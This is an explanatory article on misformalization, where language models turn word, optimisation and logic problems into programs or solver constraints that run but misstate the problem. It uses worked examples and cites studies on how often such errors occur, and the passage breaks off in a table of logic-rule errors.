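# Misformalization: when a language model turns a problem into a program that runs but computes the wrong thing

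## From a problem in words to a program that runs

Program-aided reasoning is a method of answering questions with a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model writes a short computer program instead of reasoning to the answer in sentences. An interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions, runs the program, and the output is the answer. Developers use the method for arithmetic word problems, questions about company accounts, logic puzzles, and planning tasks such as routing or scheduling, where a calculation or a search must be exact.

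In the translation step, the language model reads the problem and writes a program. In the execution step, an interpreter runs the program and returns the answer. Using an interpreter removes the model's calculation mistakes, but the interpreter receives only the program, so it cannot correct a program that misstates the problem. A misformalization occurs when the model translates the problem incorrectly but the program still runs, so the output answers a different problem from the one in the text.

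### PAL and Program of Thoughts

The method was a response to a weakness in chain of thought, which from early 2022 was the usual way to get a model through a problem of several steps. In chain of thought, the model writes out the steps in ordinary language, and it often gets the arithmetic wrong even when the steps are right. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) examined this on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, by replacing one number in a question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell sharply. *PAL* then compared the model's reasoning on 25 questions with and without the large number. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly the same both times, which suggests that arithmetic was the main fault. The sample is small, however, and in the other nine the reasoning itself differed.

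In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) gave further reasons for taking calculation away from the model. A language model cannot reliably solve polynomial equations in prose, and prose is poorly suited to repeated calculations. If each of 50 successive additions has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is about 0.5 per cent. A short loop in the programming language Python does all 50 correctly.

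The two papers appeared within days of each other in November 2022 and proposed the same solution. In PAL (program-aided language models), the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by the new question. The examples used for prose chains show a question, the steps in words and the final answer. Gao and colleagues rewrote the steps as Python and deleted the final answer. One example asks how much money Olivia has left from $23 after buying five bagels at $3 each. The program stores 23, 5 and 3 under names such as `money_initial` and `bagel_cost`, then multiplies and subtracts. The answer, 8, appears nowhere in the example. The model follows the pattern, writes a similar program for the new question and stops, and the interpreter runs the program once.

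Program of Thoughts works in much the same way, but its programs can also pass equations to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The model can declare an unknown interest rate, write down the equation the rate must satisfy, and have the library solve it. The method also works with only an instruction and no examples. Without examples, the model tended to write its reasoning as comments, lines that begin with "#" and that the interpreter skips, so Chen and colleagues lowered the probability of that character. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the model also had to match the program's output to one of the options. For example, a program would report that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, and the model then had to convert this into a time of day. This conversion happens outside the interpreter, so it is as open to error as any other step done in prose.

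Both papers promised to divide the work between the language model and the interpreter. Chen and colleagues described decoupling computation from reasoning and language understanding, with the model expressing the reasoning and the interpreter doing the computation. Gao and colleagues described the final answer as "guaranteed to be accurate, given the correctly predicted programmatic steps". The interpreter can therefore guarantee the answer only if the language model writes the correct steps.

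Experiments in the two papers show how much each half matters. Gao and colleagues had the model write Python and then work out the result itself. It solved 23.2 per cent of GSM8K, against 72.0 per cent with an interpreter, so writing code does little by itself. Chen and colleagues kept the interpreter and changed what the model wrote. The model solved 71.6 per cent of GSM8K when its programs had meaningful variable names and several steps. The figure fell to 60.2 per cent when the names were replaced with a, b and c, and to 45.8 per cent when the model had to write the whole solution as a single equation. The same interpreter ran all three kinds of program, so the 26-point gap between the best and the worst came from the translation step.

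Since 2022 the pattern has moved from prompts into products and training. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 with a built-in code interpreter, one of several such systems surveyed in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes more recent work in which researchers trained models to use an interpreter by rewarding correct final answers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an openly available Chinese model, includes standing instructions that let the model run Python up to 20 times while it reasons and tell it to prefer code to reasoning in language wherever it can. Answering a single question may now involve many small translations into code, with prose in between. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) found that several tool-using models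 took a large fraction of their final answers from the prose rather than from the interpreter's output.

### How a run can end

In any system, running a program has three possible outcomes. The program may fail to run because the model left out a bracket or used an undefined variable, or because the computation exceeded its time limit. Otherwise, it runs and returns either a wrong answer or the right one.

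The interpreter returns an error message only when the program fails to run. A developer can have the system send that message back to the model with a request to try again. If the program runs, it returns, say, a number, and nothing in the output shows whether that number is right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that "an interpreter faithfully executes a wrong program", and that translation errors pass through unchecked.

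A low crash rate is weak evidence of correctness. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey of models that write programs for planning and allocation problems, calls errors that raise no message silent formulation failures. It puts pure coding errors, the sort that an error message can help to repair, at only 21 to 31 per cent of all failures. It also cites other work in which 91.1 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs for one group of compositional problems led to a feasible solution, but only 0.5 per cent stated the problem correctly. These figures describe one model on one kind of task, so they can't be taken as a typical error rate, but they show that a model can reach feasible solutions to most problems while stating almost none of them correctly.

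### The bakery example

PAL's opening illustration is a clear example of a translation error. A bakery bakes 200 loaves on Monday morning. It sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 unsold loaves. The task is to find how many loaves the bakery has left.

The prose chain adds the sales correctly, 93 + 39 = 132, but then subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them, which gives 200 - 132 - 6 = 62. The right answer is 200 - 132 + 6 = 74.

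The arithmetic is correct, since 200 minus 132 minus 6 is 62. The answer is wrong because the model subtracted the 6 loaves that came back to the bakery, as if they had left, when it should have added them.

The program that Gao and colleagues set beside the prose chain has the sign right. Without its comments it reads:

```python
loaves_baked = 200
loaves_sold_morning = 93
loaves_sold_afternoon = 39
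loaves_returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - loaves_sold_morning - loaves_sold_afternoon + loaves_returned
```

The program prints 74. If we change the plus in the last line to a minus, it still runs without error but prints 62. The interpreter cannot detect the change, because subtracting `loaves_returned` is a legal operation. Python treats the variable's name only as a label, though the name means something to a human reader and perhaps to the language model.

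The example therefore supports less than its place at the start of the paper suggests. Gao and colleagues present PAL as a way to close the gap between correct reasoning and an incorrect answer, but the reasoning in this prose chain was incorrect, and execution could not have fixed it. The program gave the right answer because the model chose the right sign when writing the code. Writing in code may have helped it do so, since giving the returned loaves their own line and name may make it harder to lump them in with the sales. Chen and colleagues' finding that removing meaningful names hurt performance fits that idea, but one example cannot settle it. In any case, the benefit would come from the translation step, which is not guaranteed to be correct.

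The example also shows that a program can print the right answer without representing the problem correctly. If the grocery store had returned no loaves, the program with the wrong sign would print 68, which is correct, and it would pass a test on that question. A program is faithful to the problem when its quantities, relations and goal are those the problem text states, so the program with the minus sign is unfaithful whatever number it prints.

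### From Python to solvers

The bakery question more or less spells out its own calculation, which is to start with the loaves baked, subtract the sales and add the returns. Many problems don't include a procedure for finding the answer. A seating puzzle lists who may not sit beside whom, and a delivery problem gives the vans' capacities and the customers' addresses. For these, the model can write input for a solver, which is software that finds values satisfying stated constraints, or the best such values, without instructions on how to search. Gao and colleagues had already noted that PAL's Python interpreter could be replaced with "any solver, interpreter or a compiler".

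Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) made that exchange in *SatLM*. They divide question answering into parsing the text into a formal description, planning a route from the description to the answer, and executing the plan. In a prose chain, the language model does all three. In PAL and Program of Thoughts, the model parses and plans simultaneously as it writes the program, and the interpreter executes it. In SatLM, the model only parses, and the solver plans and executes.

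When a model writes a program for a solver, it specifies variables, constraints on them, and a goal. Ye and colleagues give a toy case with variables x and y, the constraints x + y = 3 and x - y = 1, and the goal of reporting x - 2. Z3, a widely used solver, finds x = 2 and y = 1, so the answer is 0. The program doesn't include the step of adding the two equations to eliminate y. In an optimisation problem, the goal is to make some quantity as large or as small as possible. The delivery firm's program might have variables for the route and load of each van, a constraint that no load exceeds the van's capacity, and the goal of minimising the total distance.

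A solver is sound if every solution it returns satisfies the constraints it receives. The solver receives only the language model's constraints, not the problem text, so soundness does not guarantee that a solution is correct for the original problem.

Ye and colleagues make the same point in logical notation. F stands for the facts in the problem text, F′ for the formulas the language model wrote, and Q′ for the quantity the model identified as the one to report. The solver looks for a value a such that F′ implies Q′ = a whatever values the variables take, and it can produce a proof of that implication. The proof applies to the original question only if F′ matches F and Q′ is what the question asked for, and the solver cannot test either condition. If the language model writes the bakery problem as `left = 200 - 93 - 39 - 6`, the solver returns 62 and can give a valid proof that 62 follows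 from that formula.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) uses this reasoning to find the source of errors. In its experiments, language models wrote programs for combinatorial problems, in which an answer is an arrangement or selection from a huge number of possibilities, and a separate checker rejected many of the answers. CP-SAT, one of the solvers used, is sound, and so is the tool that prepares models written in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints. A rejected answer from either route must therefore result from how the language model encoded the problem. In plain Python, the language model also writes the search procedure and can get that wrong too.

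A solver can detect some misformalizations for which a Python program would return a number. If the constraints contradict each other, as x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 do, the solver reports that no solution exists. If they allow several answers, as x = y + 1 and x > 0 do, SatLM can detect that and withhold an answer. Neither check catches the wrong sign in the bakery problem, because the faulty equation has exactly one solution.

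Translation errors remain common in models released in 2026, though their share of all errors varies by model. *FrontierOR* (2026), which tests programs that language models write for large optimisation problems, sorts the errors it finds by type. The largest category for Claude Opus 4.6 was wrongly specified constraints, such as a missing capacity limit, at 39.1 per cent of its errors. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 it was faulty implementation, which includes undefined variables and invalid array accesses, at 34.6 and 32.0 per cent respectively. These figures are shares of each model's errors, not failure rates. An undefined variable stops the program with an error message, whereas a program without its capacity limit can run to the end and return a plan that overloads the vans.

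## Recognising misread quantities, units and boundaries

A short arithmetic program, such as the one for the bakery, copies numbers from the problem into variables, combines them, and returns a result. The model can misread the problem at any of these stages. Someone checking the program has to compare the variables with the numbers in the problem, the operations with the relationships it describes, and the last line with the question it asks.

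### Copying quantities into variables

In the simplest kind of error, the calculation is right but the model gives a variable the wrong value. Chen and colleagues call this a value grounding error. They often found it in TAT-QA, a collection of questions about financial tables and the text around them. They put each table into the prompt as text, with one line per row and a "|" between columns. A model that needs the revenue for 2019 must find the right row and then the right column. If it takes the 2018 figure instead, the program still runs, and the answer may well look plausible because a company's revenue is often similar from one year to the next.

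The model can also copy a number correctly when the problem has since changed it. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Parrot*, give a question in which Bobby has 5 fewer than three times as many video games as Brian. Brian has 20 games but loses 5 just before the comparison. A model reasoning in prose used the 20 and answered 55. In code, the same mistake would be a single line:

```python
brian_games = 20        # faulty: 3 * brian_games - 5 gives 55
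brian_games = 20 - 5    # right:  3 * brian_games - 5 gives 40
```

Sometimes the number is in the text but the variable's name misdescribes it. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, an art gallery displays 1/3 of its pieces, and 1/6 of the displayed pieces are sculptures. Of the pieces not on display, 1/3 are paintings and 1,000 are sculptures. The question is how many pieces the gallery has. The model's program stored 1/3 as `pieces_of_art` and 1/6 as `piece_on_display`, although 1/3 is the share on display and 1/6 is the share of those that are sculptures. It then added these fractions to the 1,000 sculptures as if all three were counts:

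```python
total = 1/3 + 1/6 + 1000              # faulty: 1000.5
total = 1000 / ((1 - 1/3) * (1 - 1/3))    # right: 2250
```

The first line condenses the model's program, with one inconsistent variable name corrected. In the second line, two thirds of the pieces are in storage and two thirds of those are sculptures, so the 1,000 sculptures in storage are four ninths of the total. Here the output shows that something is wrong, because it includes half a piece of art and the total must be a whole number.

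### Units

A unit error also begins when the model writes a number into the program. Suppose a 12-litre tank fills at 250 millilitres a minute, and the question is how long it takes to fill.

```python
minutes = 12 / 250           # faulty: 0.048
minutes = 12 * 1000 / 250    # right:  48.0
```

Both numbers in the faulty line come from the problem, and dividing volume by flow is the right operation. But an ordinary Python number has no unit attached, so the interpreter divides litres by millilitres without raising an error. Names such as `tank_litres` and `flow_ml_per_minute` would make the mismatch visible to a reader, and a developer can also use software to check the units.

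The faulty answer is too small by a factor of exactly 1,000, which suggests a unit error, because a slip between metric units usually shifts the answer by a power of ten. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) found this pattern in Mistral Small 4, a language model that answered about 70 per cent of the unit-conversion questions correctly. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 differed from the right one by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. The model may have worked out the quantity in the smaller unit and reported the number as if it were in the larger one, though the outputs can't confirm this. The questions came from only four templates, and the model answered them directly instead of writing programs.

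Earlier models had trouble with units too. In *NUMCoT*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to convert quantities such as 856 grams into milligrams, sometimes with an addition or subtraction on the way. In English it got 48 per cent right when given only the question, and about 80 per cent when the prompt included four worked examples. Accuracy was 76 per cent when the necessary conversion ratios were added to that prompt, so not knowing the ratios can't explain most of the remaining errors. Some may have been arithmetic mistakes, which an interpreter would remove.

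Another possibility is that models judge quantities by rough cues. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examined comparisons such as 110 cm against 1.2 m. The difference between the bare numbers and the difference in scale between the units predicted the models' choices better than the exact converted quantities did. A model that relies on such cues could easily miss that two figures need a common unit before it divides them. However, the experiment covered only single comparisons, not the longer reasoning needed to write a program.

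A model may build on a unit error already in its reasoning. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes an experiment in which models continued chains of reasoning that contained planted mistakes. GPT-4o-mini accepted a wrongly converted value, converted it again, and reported 9,600 seconds as its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large-2512 were largely unaffected. Models often checked their work or went back after a mathematical error, but they frequently did not notice unit errors.

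Models can do better when asked to look for a mistake. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 insert nine types of error into correct solutions, including unit conversion errors. Averaged over four tasks, GPT-4 recognised that a solution with a unit error was wrong 98.8 per cent of the time, against 35.4 per cent for GPT-3.5. Every solution in the set contained an error, so a model that tended to call solutions wrong would also have scored well.

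All of this evidence concerns prose or direct answers. For programs, it suggests where the danger lies without giving a rate.

### Combining quantities

A model can copy every number correctly and still relate the numbers to each other in the wrong way. Percentages often cause this trouble because their meaning depends on what they are percentages of. Suppose someone buys a house for 80,000 and spends 50,000 on repairs, which raise the value of the house by 150 per cent. What profit would a sale at the new value bring?

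```python
new_value = (80000 + 50000) * (1 + 1.5)    # faulty: 325,000, profit 195,000
new_value = 80000 * (1 + 1.5)              # right:  200,000, profit 70,000
profit = new_value - 80000 - 50000
```

The faulty line applies the rise to everything the buyer has spent. It should apply the rise to the house's value before the repairs, and the best evidence of that value is the purchase price. The answer of 195,000 does not look absurd, unlike 0.048 minutes for filling a tank, so a reader can find this error only by asking which quantity the 150 per cent applies to. Reading "by 150 per cent" as "to 150 per cent" would be a different error. The new value would then be 120,000, and the program would output a loss of 10,000.

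Jin and colleagues print a program, written by one of their models, that uses the wrong base. In the problem, a shopkeeper gives a 5 per cent discount and still makes a profit of 31.1 per cent, and the task is to find the percentage profit without the discount.

```python
result = 31.1 * (100 - 5) / 100                 # faulty: about 29.5
result = (100 + 31.1) / (100 - 5) * 100 - 100   # right:  38
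```

A shopkeeper sells an article at a 5 per cent discount and makes a 31.1 per cent profit, and the question asks what the profit would be without the discount. If the article cost 100, it sold for 131.1, which is 95 per cent of the full price. The full price is therefore 138 and the profit 38 per cent. The model's program took 5 per cent off the profit instead of the price. Its answer looks plausible at a glance because it is close to the numbers in the question, but selling at the higher price must give a profit above 31.1 per cent, so the answer can't be right.

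### Boundaries

Boundary errors come from counting the wrong thing at the edge of a range. For example, a straight fence 60 metres long might have a post every 3 metres, including one at each end.

```python
posts = 60 // 3        # faulty: 20
posts = 60 // 3 + 1    # right:  21
```

The division counts the gaps between posts, and a straight fence has one more post than it has gaps. Dates cause the same difficulty. If an exhibition is open from the 3rd to the 17th of a month, including both days, it is open for 15 days. Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so `range(3, 17)` ends at 16:

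```python
days = len(range(3, 17))    # faulty: 14
days = len(range(3, 18))    # right:  15
```

The first line would be correct for a hotel guest who arrives on the 3rd and leaves on the 17th, because the guest stays 14 nights. A developer can't fix boundary errors by always adding one, because some problems require subtracting one. For example, cutting a rope into 3 pieces takes 2 cuts.

*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) put the rope question to three small models, Phi-3-mini, Gemma-3-4b and Llama-3.2-3B, with each cut taking a minute. All three answered 3 minutes. When told that 1 January was a Monday and asked for the weekday of 31 January, all three said Tuesday. The right answer is Wednesday, because 30 days is four weeks and two days. Two questions can't establish how common the error is, and the models answered in prose instead of writing programs.

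Loops in longer programs have boundaries too. *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) describes programs that use `<` where they need `<=`, or that start counting from 1 instead of 0. Python stops with an error if a loop runs past the end of a list, but if the loop ends one item early, the program skips the last item and still returns an answer. Such errors often stay hidden until a test uses a value at the edge. In the fence problem, a length of 3 metres exposes the mistake, because the faulty line gives one post and the fence needs one at each end.

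### Returning the result

A program can do every calculation correctly and return the wrong variable. Chen and colleagues' prompt includes a question about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much money she makes. The example program first works out that she sells 9 eggs and then multiplies by the price. A model could easily stop a step too soon:

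```python
ans = sold_eggs                      # faulty: 9
ans = sold_eggs * dollars_per_egg    # right:  18
```

Nine is the correct number of eggs Janet sells, but the question is about something else. Every earlier line matches the problem, so checking the calculation won't reveal the mistake. The reader has to compare the last line with the question.

A missing return statement is easier to catch. A Python function without one returns `None`, which a system can recognise as a missing answer. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) tested models on variants of grade-school word problems and found that most failures in code were wrong numbers. Missing results, undefined names and syntax errors made up most of the rest.

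A scorer can also mark a correct result wrong because of its format. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* includes a test with numbers in scientific notation, where a strict scorer accepted only 1.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's answers. After a fixed reformatting, 98.8 per cent were correct. A developer who read only the first figure might look for a translation error that was not there.

### Misreadings and ambiguous problems

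Some problem statements leave unclear what the program should compute. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) calls a question ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable interpretation and these lead to different answers, and underspecified if it leaves out information needed for a single correct answer. An underspecified question might ask how far an accelerating car travels without giving the acceleration or the time.

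One of its ambiguous examples asks for the covariance, a measure of how two sets of numbers vary together, of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 5). The answer is 1.25 if the numbers are the whole population and about 1.67 if they are a sample. Python's `statistics.covariance` uses the sample formula, so a model that calls it treats the numbers as a sample, perhaps without taking the other reading into account. The program is not a misformalization, because the problem's wording allows that reading.

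One can tell the two apart by looking for words in the problem that rule out the program's reading. In the house problem, the repairs raise the value, so the increase must be calculated from the value before the repairs, and 195,000 comes from a misreading. If the text said instead that someone bought a house for 80,000, repaired it for 50,000, and later saw its value rise by 150 per cent, the percentage could apply to the value before or after the repairs. If the repairs added their full cost to the value, 195,000 would then be a reasonable answer. The fence problem would also be ambiguous without the words "straight" and "at each end", because a closed loop of 60 metres needs only 20 posts.

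A problem may also leave out the unit of the answer. Jin and colleagues quote a question that asks for the speed of a 100-metre train that crosses a 300-metre bridge in 45 seconds. A program that divides 400 by 45 returns about 8.9, the correct speed in metres per second, but the reference answer is 32, the same speed in kilometres per hour. *Fragile Thoughts* warns that many of its own questions don't specify the unit of the answer, which makes apparent conversion errors harder to interpret.

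Other questions contradict themselves. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives a GSM8K example in which ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The question asks how many cows are in 8 of the stalls.

```python
cows = 8 * (20 + 40 / 20)    # twenty stalls: 176
cows = 8 * (20 + 40 / 10)    # ten stalls:    192
```

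Neither line is faithful to the whole text, because no program could be. It makes sense to remove such a question from a test or, if it comes from a user, to ask which number they meant.

Problems of this kind are a small part of GSM8K, but they matter more as models improve. *KisMATH* (2025) drew 1,000 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and examined those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the reference answer. Nine were ambiguous and 11 had a wrong reference answer, together 2 per cent of the sample. The true share may be higher, since the method misses any faulty problem on which o3 and the reference answer agreed. Faulty problems at this rate could account for half of the apparent errors of a model that fails on 4 per cent of problems, though they hardly matter for one that fails on 40 per cent.

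### How often each error occurs

Three error analyses give some idea of how failures divide between misread values and faulty reasoning, though all three used models from 2023 or before. Chen and colleagues examined by hand 198 answers marked wrong that Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, gave to numerical questions in TAT-QA. Wrong values alone accounted for 47 per cent, wrong logic alone for 33 per cent, and both together for 15 per cent. The researchers judged the remaining 5 per cent to be correct. At least one wrong value appeared in 62 per cent of the cases. This figure is probably high in large part because much of the work in TAT-QA is finding the right number in a table, whereas a typical word problem contains only a handful of numbers.

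The balance was different in harder mathematics. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, trained open models to alternate between prose and code, with up to three runs of the interpreter per problem. They then labelled 100 failures, chosen at random from the model's attempts at MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Type of failure | Share of the 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning or a missed condition | 38% |
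| Misread diagram | 21% |
| Unsuitable use of a tool | 10% |
| Syntax error | 9% |
| Error while running | 9% |
| Invented number or answer | 5% |
| Correct answer marked wrong | 5% |
| Wrong reasoning on a problem that resists being written as a program | 3% |

The interpreter would report only the syntax and running errors, 18 per cent in all. The reasoning errors can't all count as misformalizations, because some may have occurred in the prose between programs. The diagram errors are specific to this test, which supplies its diagrams as drawing commands in text, so a model has to work out the shape before it can calculate anything.

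Jin and colleagues compared solutions written as programs with solutions written in prose. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA, on MathQA, a set of math word problems, and read 50 failed solutions in each format to define error categories. GPT-4 then assigned one main error to every failed solution. About half of the prose errors were calculation mistakes (578 for LLaMA2 and 699 for CodeLLaMA). Faulty reasoning was the most common program error, and wrong variable definitions made up about a quarter of program errors. The models misunderstood the problem less often when writing programs, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the need to define variables first.

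Their quarter is well below Chen and colleagues' 62 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. The first comes from word problems and allows only one label per solution, while the second comes from financial tables and counts a solution with two faults under both. The categories also overlap. GPT-4's instructions define a variable error as an incorrect definition or assignment, but the art-gallery program, which Jin and colleagues present as an example, also adds fractions to a count.

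Counts published since 2025 fill only part of the gap. In its discussion of code failures, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* names only small, old models, such as gemma-2b and Mistral-7B. *FrontierOR* covers models from 2026, but its programs solve large optimisation problems, unlike the short calculations here. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, collected 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models and had GPT-4o describe the errors. These were not specifically errors in programs, and the newest model was o1-mini, which is well out of date.

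Within those limits, Sun and colleagues found that misreading became less common as models improved. Misunderstood requirements accounted for 10,907 of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors (11.93 per cent) and 1,699 of o1-mini's (4.83 per cent). Neglected boundary conditions, however, were absent from GPT-3.5-turbo's errors but made up 2.33 per cent of GPT-4o's. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models make subtler mistakes. The weaker model may also have usually gone wrong before the boundary mattered.

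## Recognising wrong modelling assumptions in constraints and logic

A program for a solver lists conditions instead of calculation steps that a reader can follow line by line. To check it, a reader has to work out which solutions the conditions allow and compare them with those the problem allows.

*On Testing Constraint Programs* (Lazaar, Gotlieb and Lebbah, 2010) used this comparison to define correctness. A program is over-constrained if it forbids a solution that the problem allows, and under-constrained if it allows a solution that the problem forbids. It can be both. An under-constrained program can lead the solver to return an illegal solution, such as a delivery plan that overloads a van. An over-constrained program can exclude the best solution, so that the solver reports a worse one as optimal. If it excludes every solution, the solver reports that none exists.

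Neither fault always makes the answer wrong. If the task is to find any valid seating plan, a program that forbids half of the valid plans still produces a valid one. Such a program meets the weakest of Lazaar and colleagues' four definitions of correctness, which requires that every solution the program allows is valid and that it allows at least one. Without the second requirement, a program with no solutions would pass.

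Programmers sometimes exclude valid solutions deliberately. If two vans are identical, swapping their routes produces a formally different solution without changing the plan in practice, so a programmer may require the second van's route to be no longer than the first's. This technique, called symmetry breaking, reduces the solver's work and is harmless unless the question asks for every solution or the number of solutions. Language models can get such additions wrong. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, models asked for faster programs sometimes added unverified limits or constraints that ruled out valid solutions.

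### A furniture workshop

Suppose a workshop makes tables and chairs. A table earns 50 and uses 4 units of wood, a chair earns 20 and uses 2, and there are 96 units of wood. The workshop must make at least twice as many chairs as tables. How many of each should it make to earn the most? In MiniZinc, the right program is:

```
var 0..24: tables;
var 0..48: chairs;
constraint 4 * tables + 2 * chairs <= 96;
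constraint chairs >= 2 * tables;
solve maximize 50 * tables + 20 * chairs;
```

The limits of 24 and 48 are the most the workshop could make if it used all its wood on one product. The solver returns 12 tables and 24 chairs, which earn 1,080. A unit of wood earns 12.5 in a table and only 10 in a chair, so the workshop should make as many tables as the ratio allows. One table and its two chairs use 8 units, so 96 units make 12 sets.

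Now suppose the language model writes the ratio the wrong way round:

```
constraint tables >= 2 * chairs;    % faulty
```

The solver returns 24 tables and no chairs, with a profit of 1,200. This plan meets the faulty condition, because 24 is at least twice zero, and 1,200 is the highest profit possible under that condition. But the problem requires at least 48 chairs to go with 24 tables, so the workshop can't use the plan. Someone who ran both the faulty and the correct program and kept the more profitable result would choose the faulty program's plan.

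Reversing the ratio is only one way to get it wrong. Because the workshop makes whole tables and chairs, we can count the plans that each version of the condition allows, including the plan of making nothing:

| Ratio condition in the program | Plans allowed | Tables | Chairs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `chairs >= 2 * tables` (right) | 325 | 12 | 24 | 1,080 |
| `tables >= 2 * chairs` (reversed) | 135 | 24 | 0 | 1,200 |
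| `2 * chairs >= tables` (factor on the wrong side) | 500 | 19 | 10 | 1,150 |
| no condition (dropped) | 625 | 24 | 0 | 1,200 |
| `chairs = 2 * tables` ("at least" lost) | 13 | 12 | 24 | 1,080 |

The reversed program is both over-constrained and under-constrained. Of the 135 plans it allows, the only legal one is to make nothing. The program with the factor of two on the wrong side is only under-constrained. It allows all 325 legal plans and 175 illegal ones. Its answer of 19 tables and 10 chairs looks more like a real production plan than 24 tables and no chairs, so a reader is less likely to question it.

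The last version is over-constrained: it forbids 312 legal plans. It still gives the right answer because the best legal plan happens to have exactly two chairs per table. If chairs earned 30 instead of 20, the correct program would return 48 chairs and no tables, for a profit of 1,440. The version with the equals sign would still return 12 tables and 24 chairs, for a profit of 1,320, so the workshop would unknowingly earn 120 less than it could.

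This missed optimum is harder to notice than an illegal plan. Anyone who compares 24 tables and no chairs with the problem text will see that the chairs are missing. The plan that earns 1,320 meets every condition in the text, so the same comparison won't reveal the error. To notice it, someone has to find a better legal plan or read the constraint itself.

### What the reported optimum reveals

If a program allows every legal solution and some illegal ones, the optimum it reports can't be worse than the true one, because the true optimum is still among the candidates. If it allows only some of the legal solutions, the optimum it reports can't be better than the true one. A solver given an objective looks for the best solution the program allows, so it will return an illegal one whenever it beats every legal one. Without an objective, the solver might return a legal solution to the same faulty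 program by chance.

Lazaar and colleagues' main example shows the same effect. A Golomb ruler is a ruler on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart, and the task is to find the shortest one with a given number of marks. Lazaar and colleagues took a program optimised for speed and removed the constraint that all the distances must differ. The program still gave correct rulers for small numbers of marks. With eight marks, however, their testing tool found in under six seconds that the program accepted marks at 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 26, 27 and 28, where 0 and 1 are one unit apart and so are 26 and 27. The shortest valid ruler with eight marks is 34 units long, so the faulty program would report a ruler that is too short.

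However, the optimum isn't enough to identify the error. In the workshop example, dropping the ratio and reversing it both give 24 tables and a profit of 1,200. A mistake in the goal, such as entering 60 as the profit on a table, would also raise the reported profit without allowing any illegal plans.

### False reports that no solution exists

A language model can make a solvable problem impossible by adding an assumption that seems too obvious to question. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a travel-planning question from a test set. A traveller has seven days for three cities and wants four days in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, with a workshop in Tallinn on days 6 and 7. The only direct flights are between Madrid and Dublin and between Dublin and Tallinn.

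The stays add up to nine days, but the trip lasts seven. The test counts a travel day towards both cities, so the traveller can be in Madrid on days 1 to 4, in Dublin on days 4 to 6, and in Tallinn on days 6 and 7. A program that assigns each day to exactly one city needs nine days, so the solver will report that no plan exists. The question doesn't specify how to count a travel day, but the stays fit into seven days only if they overlap.

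A report of "no solution" is a useful warning if the developer knows that a solution exists, as in most tests. Outside tests it is ambiguous, because the solver gives the same report whether the program is wrong or the problem really has no solution, as when a delivery firm has too few vans for its orders.

### Preferences and goals

Many practical problems mix requirements with preferences. A hospital must cover every shift, for example, but it only tries to respect a nurse's wish to avoid nights. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) calls these hard and soft constraints. A program is over-constrained if the language model turns a preference into a hard constraint, and under-constrained if it turns a requirement into a soft one.

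In their system, the language model describes the problem in a fixed grammar, and ordinary software converts the description into solver code. On 180 travel problems, the language model treated 17 of 124 preferences as requirements and 5 of 116 requirements as preferences. The first mistake was harmless in 11 of the 17 cases, and the second never caused a wrong answer. This may be because the best plan often satisfies a condition whether or not the program enforces it, as in the version of the workshop program with the equals sign.

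Comparing the two sets of solutions does not catch every misformalization, because a program can allow exactly the right solutions but rank them wrongly. Goel and colleagues therefore treat two optimisation problems as equivalent only if they have the same legal solutions, ranked in the same order. In one of their problems, a buyer wants the laptop that meets the most of five equally important wishes, and price only breaks ties. The language model kept all five wishes but combined them with price in a single score, so a low price could make up for an unmet wish. The solver chose a laptop that met three wishes although another met four. A second problem ranked wishes in the form "we would sooner run without *X* than without *Y*", and the language model reversed the order.

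Wrong modelling assumptions rarely trigger an error message. The system failed on 41 of the 355 problems that included preferences. One failure was technical, and the other 40 were wrong answers.

### Errors in logic

Logic problems state rules instead of quantities, and a small change in a rule can alter what it permits. The rules below might apply at a parcel depot. An arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right side".

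| Error | Rule in words | Faulty | Right | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed implication | Every fragile parcel goes by van. | van → fragile | fragile → van | both |
| "Some" for "all" | Every parcel has a label. | at least one parcel: label | every parcel: label | under-constrained |
| Dropped condition | Heavy parcels going abroad need a form. | heavy → form | heavy and abroad → form | over-constrained |
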